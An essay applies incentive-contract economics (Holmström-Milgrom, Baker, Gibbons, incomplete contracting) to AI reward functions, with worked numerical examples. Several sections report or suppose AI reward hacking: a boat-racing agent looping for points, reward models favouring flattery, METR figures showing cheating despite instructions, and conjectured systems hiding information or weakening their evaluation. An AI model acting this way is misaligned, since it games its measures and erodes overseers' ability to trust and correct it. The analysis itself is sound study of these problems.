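Holmström and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why firms usually give employees much weaker incentives than they give independent contractors. A worker often produces output that the firm can measure and also looks after an asset whose value the firm can't measure, such as customers' goodwill. If the firm owns the asset, a bonus on output draws the worker away from looking after it. If effort is perfectly interchangeable between the two activities, and both are important enough, the firm should pay a fixed wage.

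A worker who owns the asset already gains from looking after it, so he also needs a strong reward for output. Otherwise he will be too careful with the asset and produce too little. Ownership exposes him to swings in the asset's value, so it suits workers who tolerate risk and assets whose value is fairly steady.

Fast-food chains run some restaurants themselves and franchise others that are otherwise very similar. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, so they in effect earned a commission of at least 90 per cent, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profit. This contrast fits the theory well, but chains also choose which restaurants to franchise, and those may differ from the rest in ways that affect the best form of pay.

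### Limits on competing activities

A principal can also make a task more attractive by taking away the alternatives. Holmström and Milgrom assume that employers find it easier to ban an activity than to ration it. A rule against personal phone calls, for example, is easier to enforce than one that limits them to 2 per cent of the working day.

Suppose an hour of an employee's work is worth $10 to the firm, and t hours of personal business are worth $20√t to her. She does personal business until another hour of it is worth no more to her than the commission she would earn by working.

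If the commission comes to $8 for an hour's work, she spends about 1.6 hours on personal business. This is worth $25 to her and costs the firm about $16 of output, so the firm should allow it and can pay her a lower salary in return. If the commission is only $4, she spends 6.25 hours. This is worth $50 to her but costs the firm $62.50 of output, so the firm should ban it. With these figures, the dividing line is a commission of $5.

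The activity is the same in both cases, but her pay draws her back to work more strongly in one than in the other. When performance measures are noisier, the firm should pay weaker commissions, and it should then ban more activities because commissions do less to keep her working. Holmström and Milgrom therefore see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure, and they expect people with strong performance pay to have more freedom. A firm may even ban an activity that is worth more to the employee than one it allows, if she would be tempted to spend too long on it.

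Holmström and Milgrom apply this argument to research by Anderson and Schmittlein on electronics manufacturers, some of which used both their own salespeople and independent representatives. The best predictor of whether a manufacturer used its own salespeople was the perceived difficulty of measuring each person's sales. Holmström adds that the independent representatives lived entirely on commission and could sell other manufacturers' products, while employees received fixed wages and could not.

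This pattern fits the theory of competing activities, since a firm that can't reward sales accurately has more reason to stop its salespeople from working for others. But it fits the theory of asset ownership equally well, if the asset is customers' goodwill. Holmström and Milgrom offer both explanations, and the evidence doesn't show which mechanism matters more.

### Separating measurable from unmeasurable work

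A school could also assign basic skills and higher-order thinking to different teachers. In the example with C₁₂ at 0.5, the best bonus for a teacher who taught both was 0.29. A teacher who teaches only basic skills has no other task to neglect, so the school can pay her a bonus of 0.50. The other teacher receives a fixed salary and teaches higher-order thinking as well as she is willing to without a bonus.

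Holmström and Milgrom extend their model to two identical workers and a large number of small tasks. They find that the workers should not share any task, because both would then bear the risk of its noisy measure. One worker should take the tasks that are easier to measure, and the other should take the harder ones. The first worker should receive stronger incentives and work harder, even though the two are identical.

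To see why sorting saves money, take four tasks. Two have perfect measures and need 0.35 units of effort each, and two have noisy measures, with rσ² equal to 1, and need 0.15 each. Let a worker's total effort T cost him ½T², so that a bonus of b on every task makes him supply b units in all. (He needs the same rate on every task, or he would neglect the ones that paid less.)

If each worker takes one task of each kind, each must supply 0.5 units of effort and needs a rate of 0.5. Their effort costs 0.25 in total, and the risk costs another 0.25. If one worker takes both well-measured tasks and the other takes both noisy ones, the rates are 0.7 and 0.3. The uneven workload raises the cost of effort to 0.29, but the risk costs only 0.09 because the rate on the noisy tasks has dropped to 0.3. The total cost falls from 0.50 to 0.38, while every task receives the same effort.

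Some tasks cannot be separated this way. Holmström and Milgrom point out that a worker on piece rates can always work faster by giving less attention to detail, and a manager cannot assign speed to one person and attention to detail to another. They also assume that errors in different measures are unrelated. If the errors tend to move together, the principal may do better to split similar tasks between the workers and compare their results.

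The case for narrow jobs also depends on why strong incentives are expensive. In the 1991 model, they are expensive because the agent dislikes risk, and substitution between tasks is the reason to separate them. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, assumes instead that workers don't mind risk but that the firm can't make them pay for poor results. Firms in his model also narrow jobs to stop workers from concentrating on the tasks that pay well, but they have less reason to do so when workers hold themselves to moral standards or when the tasks are closer substitutes. The result for closer substitutes is the opposite of what Holmström and Milgrom's argument suggests.

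## Baker and Gibbons: what makes a measure worth rewarding

Holmström and Milgrom take the available measures as given and ask how strongly to reward each one. A principal who can choose among measures also needs to know which ones are worth a large bonus. George Baker addressed this question in a 1992 model, in which a measure is valuable if the agent's actions affect it in the same circumstances in which they affect the target. A measure may fail this test even if it usually rises and falls with the target.

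### Jobs on which the measure responds

In Baker's model, the agent learns something about each job before he decides how hard to work on it. For example, a mechanic who has looked under the bonnet knows whether another hour's work would make the car safer and whether it would add to the bill, but his employer knows neither.

Let v be the amount by which one more unit of effort raises V on a particular job, and p the amount by which it raises P. Both vary from job to job, and the units are such that each averages 1. The model then needs three quantities:

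- sV is the standard deviation of v, or how much the target's response varies between jobs.
- sP is the standard deviation of p, the same thing for the measure.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between v and p across jobs.

Effort of a units costs the agent ½a², and he doesn't mind risk. On each job he works until one more unit costs him as much as it earns, which happens at a = bp. This adds bvp to V at a cost of ½b²p². Averaged over all jobs, vp is ρ·sV·sP + 1 and p² is sP² + 1, so the surplus (the target less the cost of effort) is greatest at

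b* = (ρ·sV·sP + 1) / (sP² + 1)

If ρ is 0.5 and both standard deviations are 1, the best bonus is 0.75. In an example with eight jobs that fits these figures, a unit of effort raises both V and P by 2 on three jobs, neither on another three, only V by 2 on the seventh, and only P by 2 on the eighth. At a bonus of 0.75, the agent puts 1.5 units of effort into each of the four jobs where effort raises P. His effort on the eighth job is wasted because it doesn't raise V, and he puts no effort into the seventh, where it would have raised V. The average surplus is 0.56 per job, compared with 1 in the first best.

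If ρ is 0 and sP is 3, the best bonus falls to 0.1, because the measure now responds very strongly on a few jobs for reasons unrelated to the target. With sV still at 1, even the best bonus captures only 5 per cent of the first best, and a bonus of 1 would lose 4 per job.

The agent's knowledge of each job can help or harm the principal. If the agent had to choose his effort before seeing each job, he would work equally hard on all of them, the best bonus would be 1, and the average surplus would be 0.5. His knowledge raises the average surplus slightly in the first case, to 0.56. In the second case, the average surplus falls to 0.05 because he uses his knowledge to find the jobs on which the measure is easy to raise.

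### Two actions and the angle between them

Gibbons sets out a version in which the agent has no private knowledge but chooses the levels of two actions, a₁ and a₂:

V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

P = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

cost of effort = ½a₁² + ½a₂²

Each f is the amount that an action adds to the target, and each g is the amount that the action adds to the measure. Random noise also affects V and P, but an agent who is indifferent to risk ignores it. Doing more of one action doesn't make the other harder, so the model has no effort substitution of the kind Holmström and Milgrom studied.

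One more unit of a₁ earns the agent bg₁ and costs him a₁, so he chooses a₁ = bg₁ and, by the same reasoning, a₂ = bg₂. The surplus is therefore b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g), where f·g stands for f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and g·g for g₁² + g₂². It is greatest at

b* = (f·g) / (g·g)

This is the 1992 formula again, with actions in place of jobs.

On a graph, f and g are two arrows, and θ is the angle between them. The best bonus equals the length of f divided by the length of g, times cos θ. The lengths account for scale. If a firm records P in cents instead of dollars, g becomes 100 times longer and the best bonus 100 times smaller, and the agent behaves as before. The cosine expresses the measure's *congruence*, or how closely the actions that raise P match those that raise V. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive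 Contracts*, uses the angle to gauge distortion, one of the two properties by which he describes any measure.

The angle also determines what share of the first-best surplus the principal can achieve. At b*, the surplus is ½(f·g)²/(g·g). If the principal could reward V itself, the agent would choose a₁ = f₁ and a₂ = f₂, and the surplus would be ½(f·f). The ratio of the first surplus to the second is cos²θ, which Budde (2006) uses as an index of congruence in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*. A measure that captures only one of two equally valuable actions, or that rewards a useless action as much as a useful one, is at 45 degrees to the target and can achieve half the first-best surplus. A measure that responds only to the useless action is at 90 degrees and achieves none of it.

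Suppose f is (2, 1) and g is (1, 3), so the second action adds less to the target than the first but much more to the measure. Then f·g is 5, g·g is 10 and the best bonus is 0.5. The table compares this with two larger bonuses and with the first best.

| Reward | a₁ | a₂ | P | V | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per unit of P | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 per unit of P | 1 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
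| 2 per unit of P | 2 | 6 | 20 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 1 per unit of V (first best) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

### Wasted effort and a falling target

In this example, V doubles each time the bonus doubles, even as the surplus drops to −10. In the linear model, the target rises with b whenever f·g is positive, and an excessive bonus reduces the surplus by wasting effort. At a bonus of 1, the agent produces a V of 5, the same as in the first best, but his effort costs twice as much.

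An employer has to care about wasted effort because she pays for it through the salary. A designer who trains a language model pays for computing time but doesn't have to compensate the model for its effort. If she cares only about V, then in the linear model she has no reason to stop training.

The target can fall if the harm from one action grows faster than that action's contribution to the measure. Suppose that

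V = a₁ − 0.1a₂²

P = a₁ + a₂

and effort costs the same as before. The agent sets both actions equal to b, so P is 2b and V is b − 0.1b². At a bonus of 1, V is 0.9. It peaks at 2.5 when b is 5, returns to zero when b is 10 and is negative after that, while P keeps rising. In the Sears repair shops, a₂ could be the selling of unneeded repairs. A few of them might go unnoticed, whereas a great many would bring in state officials.

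An employer who counts the cost of effort should set the bonus at about 0.45, far below the level at which V peaks. A designer who cares only about V could raise the bonus to 5, where V peaks, but early results would not show her that V falls beyond that point. If she tried bonuses of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, V would rise with each increase, and its correlation with P would be above 0.99.

The peak comes from the squared term. If V were a₁ − 0.5a₂, V would rise indefinitely at half the rate of b, even though the second action would always be harmful. If V were a₁ − 2a₂, V would fall from the start. So we can't conclude from theory alone that a trained system's true performance will rise and then fall.

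### When a distorted measure is the better choice

Baker's second property is risk. If the agent dislikes uncertain pay, the best bonus falls to (f·g)/(g·g + rσ²), where r again measures his dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure. Budde shows that the surplus then equals the first-best surplus multiplied by cos²θ for congruence and by (g·g)/(g·g + rσ²) for precision.

A principal may therefore prefer a distorted measure to a congruent one. Without noise, the distorted measure in the table would yield a surplus of 1.25. A perfectly congruent measure with g equal to (2, 1) and rσ² equal to 15 would yield about 0.63, a quarter of the first best. Gibbons concludes that congruence matters more than noise, but he had already assumed that the agent was indifferent to risk.

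The angle is also less reliable when some tasks are harder than others. In *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, Schnedler (2006) compares measures that are equally responsive, given their noise. He proves that the congruent one is certain to be best only if all tasks are equally difficult and don't affect one another's cost. Suppose that two tasks are equally valuable but effort on the second costs four times as much, and that rσ² is 10. A measure with g equal to (1.4, 0.2) yields about a quarter more surplus than the congruent measure (1, 1). The first measure does better because a bonus exposes the agent to risk whichever task it encourages, but induces more effort on the easy one. In the published version, *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?* (Schnedler, 2008), the best measure is "tilted toward tasks that the agent finds easy".

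The result also changes when doing one task makes another easier. In an example of Budde's, two tasks help each other in this way, and the measure rewards both equally, but only the first is valuable. The measure can achieve three-quarters of the first best, rather than the half predicted from the angle, because even in the first best the agent would do some of the second task to make the first easier. Budde concludes that a measure's resemblance to the target is useful only as far as it leads the agent to the right actions.

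The agent may also have reasons other than a bonus to raise the measure. Baker gives the example of a school system that tests its pupils but doesn't pay teachers for the scores, which stay informative because teachers earn nothing by teaching to the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) reply in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* that teachers may teach to the test anyway if good scores bring a later pay rise or a better class, so b can in effect be positive without a bonus.

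They also find that these other incentives can make a distorted measure better than a congruent one. Suppose quantity and quality are equally valuable, with f equal to (1, 1), and an agent already supplies one unit of quality out of concern for her reputation. A bonus of 1 on quantity alone achieves the first best, with a surplus of 1. A bonus on a perfectly congruent measure of both would lead her to do too much quality work, and the surplus would be at most 0.75. A principal therefore has to judge a measure together with everything else that influences the agent. Likewise, when a reward function adds up several scores, each score has to be judged together with the others.

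### Correlation without congruence

People choosing a measure often check how closely it tracked the target in the past, but Gibbons explains why this can mislead. In his example, P is a division's earnings and V is the firm's share price. Both rise in a boom and fall in a recession, so they may be highly correlated. But earnings reflect only what managers do for the short run, while the share price also reflects what they do for the long run.

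Suppose the business cycle moves both figures with a standard deviation of 3, and each has separate noise with a standard deviation of 1. As long as managers behave the same way every year, the correlation is 0.9. If short-run and long-run actions are equally valuable and earnings respond only to short-run actions, f is (1, 1) and g is (1, 0), and a bonus on earnings can achieve half the first best. If long-run investment also reduces this year's earnings, g might be (1, −1). The correlation in the old records would still be 0.9, but the bonus would achieve nothing, because managers would cut investment by as much as they raised short-run effort.

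The same mistake is possible with a reward model, where differences in question difficulty can take the place of the business cycle. Imagine that people rate a plain answer and a flattering one to each of two questions, and a reward model scores the same four answers.

| Question | Answer | People's rating | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Plain | 8 | 7 |
| Easy | Flattering | 7 | 8 |
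| Hard | Plain | 3 | 2 |
| Hard | Flattering | 2 | 3 |

The correlation between ratings and scores is 0.92, but the reward model gives the worse answer the higher score on both questions. Training can change only the answers, so the language model will learn to flatter.

Developers avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question. They usually measure *ranking accuracy*, the share of cases in which the reward model scores the best answer above the others, which would be zero in this example. But the result still depends on which answers the test includes. In the linear model, if a sample varies the two actions independently and by equal amounts, and there is no noise, the correlation between V and P is cos θ, which is 0.71 for f = (2, 1) and g = (1, 3). If the sample varies only the first action, the correlation is 1, although a reward for P will mostly increase the second action.

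Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this problem into their definition of reward hacking. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, the "base policy". Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. Under human-like driving, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys, but a system trained to maximise average speed lengthened total journey times. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in a language model trained on a reward model. Researchers already knew that these settings were prone to reward hacking, so the results show that a correlation can break down under optimisation, but they don't show how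 often this happens.

But Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the correlation guarantees some improvement in the true reward if training keeps the system close enough to the base policy, and that a stronger correlation allows the system to move further from that policy. Their correlation comes from differences in behaviour, unlike Gibbons's, which comes mostly from the business cycle.

Ranking accuracy is an inconsistent predictor of how well a reward model will train another model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes results for eight strong ones that its creators also used to train other models by reinforcement learning. The reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the models they trained all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best of them. Since all eight reward models were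 strong, these results provide little evidence about whether the benchmark can identify a bad one.

*R-Align* (2026) reports a larger difference in outcomes. Two reward models that scored similarly on three benchmarks were each used to train a copy of the same language model under the same conditions. Reward rose steadily for both copies, but one kept improving on independent tests while the other's performance collapsed. That result comes from only one pair of reward models, whereas *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares 17. Accuracy on one benchmark, M-RewardBench, explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in how well the trained models performed, while accuracy on another, CARE, explained more than 60 per cent. So a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can help predict how well the trained model will perform, but developers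 can't assume that this holds for any particular benchmark.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation based on the fact that ranking accuracy counts every error as equally harmful. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes an answer up in proportion to its current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. Suppose mediocre, excellent and bad answers have true values of 0.5, 1 and 0, and a language model gives them 60, 1 and 39 per cent of the time. The average value is 0.31, so a perfectly accurate reward pushes the mediocre answer up more than 16 times as hard as the excellent one. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer is pushed up. This error helps training, and Shang and colleagues prove that without it training can stall near the mediocre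 answer for an arbitrarily long time.

They adjusted ranking accuracy to account for how much harm each error does. In their experiments, the adjusted versions usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. As with Schnedler's easy tasks, a designer can't judge the measure without knowing how the agent (here, the starting model and the training algorithm) will respond to it.

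Shang and colleagues also find that errors on answers the starting model almost never gives have a negligible effect. But their proof covers a fixed length of training. The maximum starting probability it allows for those answers shrinks exponentially with that length, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

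## The incomplete-contract view: a reward function has missing terms

In Baker's model, a measure fails when it rewards actions in the wrong proportions. A measure can also fail by leaving something out, even if it is accurate about everything it covers. A contract with such a gap is called an *incomplete contract*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. People manage with incomplete contracts because courts, customs and shared understanding fill the gaps, but nothing similar fills the gaps in a reward function.

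### Gaps in contracts and in reward functions

A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably didn't mean the seller to deliver after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, but the agreement includes neither exception.

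They match the usual reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for gaps in reward functions:

| Contract | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | Designers overlook a side effect |
| Drafting another clause costs too much | Engineering a fuller reward costs too much |
| No court could verify the facts | No known training method can teach the behaviour |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward |
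| The parties expect a court to settle the matter | Designers leave the matter to a third party |
| One party gains by keeping quiet | Designers withhold information on purpose, or an advanced system hides it to protect its current reward |

The top row covers a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game and rewarded for points. It learned to circle around targets that earned points, and it never finished the race. Designers leave other gaps deliberately, which is sensible if they will soon know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them.

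### The vase and the implied term

Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. Later, someone puts a vase on its route. Breaking the vase doesn't affect the reward, so the robot ignores the vase. A person paid per box, with no mention of vases in the contract, would walk around it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the difference by *implied terms*, which are obligations that a contract includes without stating them. If the worker broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Both she and her employer know this in advance, so they can safely sign a contract they know is incomplete. A court can also settle disputes over things the contract doesn't mention. A reward function returns a number whatever happens, so if it leaves out the vase, breaking it carries no penalty.

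Adding a clause about vases would not be enough. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, the carrier should perhaps break the vase to arrive in time, but perhaps not if the patients believe the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that listing a community's norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They propose building systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn in a particular situation and treat that condemnation as a penalty. They conjecture that any robust solution will need outside help of this kind.

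People fill in a contract's missing terms less reliably than the vase example suggests. Diagnosing cars honestly was surely an implied term of the Sears mechanics' job, but they still made unneeded repairs. Implied terms restrain people only when the expected penalty, including a bad conscience, outweighs the gain from ignoring them.

The robot also knows much less about norms than a current language model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) agrees that language models absorb many signals about norms in training, but argues that developers have neglected context-dependent rules. For example, a model might suggest an evening in a bar to someone in a place that prohibits alcohol. The people who compare answers for a reward model also apply their own norms, so some implied terms affect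 the scores without anyone writing them down, at least for the kinds of answer those people see.

But a model can have information about a norm without giving it much weight. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from an AI safety institute, reproduces figures that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published in 2025. The rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent with the original instructions. METR then tried several wordings that turned the implied term into an express one. The rate was still 80 per cent with "Please do not cheat", 95 per cent when METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer would probably have intended, and 70 per cent with two other wordings. The table gives no sample sizes, so the differences between wordings may be due to chance, but no wording came close to stopping the behaviour.

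Stanczak and colleagues also suggest filling gaps with *constitutions*, which are written principles that developers train a model to apply. A principle covers more situations than a specific clause, but someone still has to interpret it. They point out that even a rule against "harmful bias" is incomplete, because what counts as harmful or as bias depends on the context. Their position paper deliberately leaves out technical detail, and it proposes research on these supplements without testing whether they work.

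### How much damage an omission can do

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse omissions mathematically. Their model has these parts:

- L attributes of the world matter to the principal, and V rises with each of them.
- The proxy objective P includes only J of the L attributes, and rises with each one it includes.
- All the attributes draw on a limited resource. Raising one uses some of it, and lowering one frees some.
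- Each attribute has a floor, below which it cannot fall.
- The system keeps changing the world until P is as high as the resource allows, or rises without limit.

(Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write U for V and Ũ for P.)

The proxy measures the included attributes without error. The harm arises because the included and omitted attributes compete for the same resource. While an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can lower it and use the freed resource to raise an included one. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

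Leaving terms out of a reward function isn't always disastrous. In an example by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a platform that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of its community. The true value, V, is the sum of the four, none can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a V of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero. V is then 14.1, about 70 per cent of the best possible value. A platform that started with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6.8 each of the others, for a V of 17.6, would end up worse off than it began, though V could rise to 20 on the way.

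Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two further conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. More exactly, for any level of V, the possible states that reach at least that level must form a *compact* set, so that no attribute can run off to infinity in either direction while V stays above that level.
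- At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor.

If the compactness condition holds, then for any level of V, there is a floor low enough that the system ends below that level. This is true for any choice of J attributes in the proxy and any route the system takes. If the condition fails, the system can raise some proxy as high as possible while V keeps returning to a tolerable level.

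An attribute's *sensitivity* is the gain in V per unit of the resource spent on it. The compactness condition holds, for example, if sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and eventually shrinks towards zero. This assumes that V and resource use are both sums of separate terms, and that each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

To see the collapse in numbers, take two attributes, s₁ and s₂, which can add up to at most 2, and let

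V = 2 − e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂)

where e is about 2.718. Each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, while each unit lost does more harm than the last. The proxy includes only s₁.

| s₁ (included) | s₂ (omitted) | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.77 |
| 4 | −2 | −5.41 |
| 6 | −4 | −52.60 |

The system starts in the top row and works down the table until s₂ reaches its floor. With a floor of 0, the principal ends up no worse off than at the start. With a floor of −4, she loses more than 50 units of V for the sake of six units of s₁.

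If V were s₁ + s₂, it would stay at 2 however far the system optimized, because the gain in one attribute would fully offset the loss in the other. The compactness condition fails in that case, just as V never peaked in the linear version of Baker's model. The theorem also assumes that the system optimizes the proxy fully, so it doesn't cover a designer who stops training early or limits optimization with a KL penalty.

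### Restricting side effects or revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two solutions. In the first, the designer requires the system to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, and makes P value the included attributes as V does when the omitted ones are fixed at those values. Any gain in P is then an equal gain in V. If both attributes in the example start at 0, with the resource unused, the system raises s₁ to 2 and stops. V rises from 0 to 0.86, below its maximum of 1.26, but the system does no harm. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, it is difficult to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has been able to list.

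The other solution is for the principal to review the results at regular intervals and either revise the proxy or switch the system off. Reviews alone are not enough, because in the worst case the system could do enormous damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one before the next review. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for the included ones.

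The principal then includes the J attributes with the highest sensitivity. For small enough changes, any gain in P now raises V, so she can make repeated improvements if the system moves slowly relative to how often she reviews it. In the top row of the table, the sensitivity of s₁ is 1 and that of s₂ is 0.14. She includes s₁ and stops the system when both attributes reach 1, where their sensitivities are equal.

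With more attributes, this method can stall. Suppose there are three attributes whose sum can be at most 3, and V is 3 − e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂) − e^(−s₃). They start at 0, 0 and 3, where V is 0.95, compared with a maximum of 1.90. The principal can include only one attribute in the reward function. The two at zero tie for the highest sensitivity, so including either could lead the system to take resources from the other, and the guarantee no longer holds.

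The principal can solve this problem by combining the escapes if she can include two attributes. She includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system must leave the remaining one unchanged. In the example, the system would move the first and third attributes to 1.5 each, which raises V to 1.55. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated rounds approach the best outcome.

These results require the principal to know at each review which attributes matter most at that moment, even though she could not write down everything that matters at the start. She must also remain able to revise the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the system must not obstruct her.

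### Wang and Huang's distortion index

Wang and Huang treat missing terms as a case of Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model. Here, a system's work has N dimensions of quality, and evaluation covers K of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among all N. A dimension has a value w to the principal and, if evaluation covers it, a reward weight r. The system acts as though each dimension had an *effective weight*:

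evaluated: λr + (1 − λ)w

not evaluated: (1 − λ)w

The number λ measures how much the reward influences the system relative to the principal's own values. It ranges from 0, where the system has fully internalised what the principal wants, to 1, where only the reward matters.

The *distortion index*, D, is the effective weight divided by w, so it equals 1 − λ for any unevaluated dimension. Wang and Huang suggest that developers estimate r by examining the reward model, then calculate the index before releasing a system. They read an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort and one below 1 as a sign of too little.

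According to their Proposition 1, the system puts too little effort into every unevaluated dimension, whatever the training method. They conclude that reward hacking is an equilibrium, not a bug that developers can correct. The proposition is correct if no reward weight is negative and if quality in each dimension depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns. Under these conditions, no dimension has an index below 1 − λ, so unevaluated dimensions lose effort to any rewarded dimension.

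But the threshold of 1 for too much effort is wrong. Suppose there are two dimensions, each worth 1, and quality is the square root of effort. Evaluation covers only one dimension, with r = 0.5 and λ = 0.5. The index is 0.75 for the evaluated dimension and 0.5 for the other. Both are below 1, so the threshold implies that both dimensions receive too little effort. That is impossible because the system uses its entire fixed budget.

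With square roots, effort goes to the dimensions in proportion to the squares of their effective weights, here 0.5625 and 0.25. The evaluated dimension therefore receives 69 per cent of the effort, compared with 50 per cent in the first best. A developer who took the index of 0.75 as a sign of neglect might raise r to 1. This would bring the index to its apparent ideal of 1, but it would also raise the dimension's share of effort to 80 per cent.

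An index is informative only when compared with the others. In the original example, the dividing line between too much and too little effort is about 0.64. Wang and Huang also recommend ranking dimensions by their index, and this ranking correctly identifies which of the two receives too much effort.

### Coverage as systems gain tools

Proposition 2 is about systems that use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Wang and Huang count the interaction between any two tools as a further dimension of quality, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, coverage (K/N) falls towards zero.

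Suppose developers can check ten pairwise interactions for each tool. With 20 tools there are 190 pairs, so they can check them all. With 100 tools they can check 1,000 of 4,950 pairs, or about 20 per cent, and with 1,000 tools only about 2 per cent.

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every pair of tools as another dimension that matters. Many tools may hardly affect one another, and developers can check the most important combinations first, so coverage weighted by value may fall much more slowly than coverage measured by the number of pairs.

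An evaluator could also judge the finished work as a whole. Wang and Huang reply that such an evaluator covers only one dimension, however much it takes into account, because it returns one number. But in the two-action model of the previous section, one number is enough to achieve the first best if it is perfectly congruent with V, so congruence matters more than the number of scores.

Part (c) of the proposition also claims that distortion grows as coverage falls, citing Proposition 1. This claim is false in general, and Proposition 1 doesn't support it, because it only compares the system's effort with the first best at a given level of coverage. The table shows the percentage of the first-best V lost when every dimension is worth 1, every evaluated dimension has an accurate r of 1, and quality is again the square root of effort.

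| Coverage | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 0.9 | Loss at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 22.6 | 29.3 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 42.4 | 68.4 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 22.7 | 90.0 |

The loss keeps growing only when λ is 1. If the system has internalised the principal's values even slightly, the loss rises and then falls. It falls because, when evaluation covers almost nothing, few dimensions can draw effort away, and the system divides most of its effort as the principal would want.

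As coverage falls, each evaluated dimension attracts a more excessive share of effort, up to a limit. The share never exceeds four times the first best at a λ of 0.5, or a hundred times at 0.9. Wang and Huang's claim that hacking becomes more severe without bound is true in this example only when the system has no internalised values.

Their inequality means that wider coverage is worth more when internalisation is poor, so wider coverage and better internalisation are substitutes. They also state, however, that the two are complements, each making the other more useful. The upper rows of the table fit the inequality. Raising coverage from 50 to 100 per cent recovers 22.6 per cent of the first best when λ is 0.9, but only 5.1 per cent when it is 0.5.

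### Conjectures about systems that weaken their own evaluation

Both propositions take the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang also consider systems that can make the evaluation less effective, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. They conjecture that above some threshold of capability, a system gains by diverting some effort to this. They suggest there may be a "capability trap" around the threshold, where a more capable system leaves the principal worse off.

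They present both ideas as conjectures with only partial supporting analysis. They assume that evaluation coverage stays the same or shrinks as systems become more capable, which they call plausible but open to question. To prove that the threshold exists, they would also have to show that the net benefit of weakening the evaluation changes in a consistent direction as capability grows, and they have not shown this in general.

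Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose one for Proposition 2. Researchers would give the same AI model progressively larger sets of tools and measure its quality on dimensions the evaluation ignores. They predict that quality will fall. But in their theoretical model, spreading a fixed budget of effort over more dimensions would lower the quality of each one even without distortion. To test for distortion, researchers would also need to estimate how well the AI model could do with the same tools if its evaluation covered every dimension.

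## Selection alone favours measurement error

In the models so far, someone or something responds to the reward: a teacher drills spelling, or a system reduces an attribute that the proxy omits. But a measure can mislead even when nobody responds to it. An owner who promotes the mechanic with the highest performance figure tends to pick one whose figure contains an unusually large error, because the highest figure is probably due to luck as well as good work.

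### From auctions to decisions

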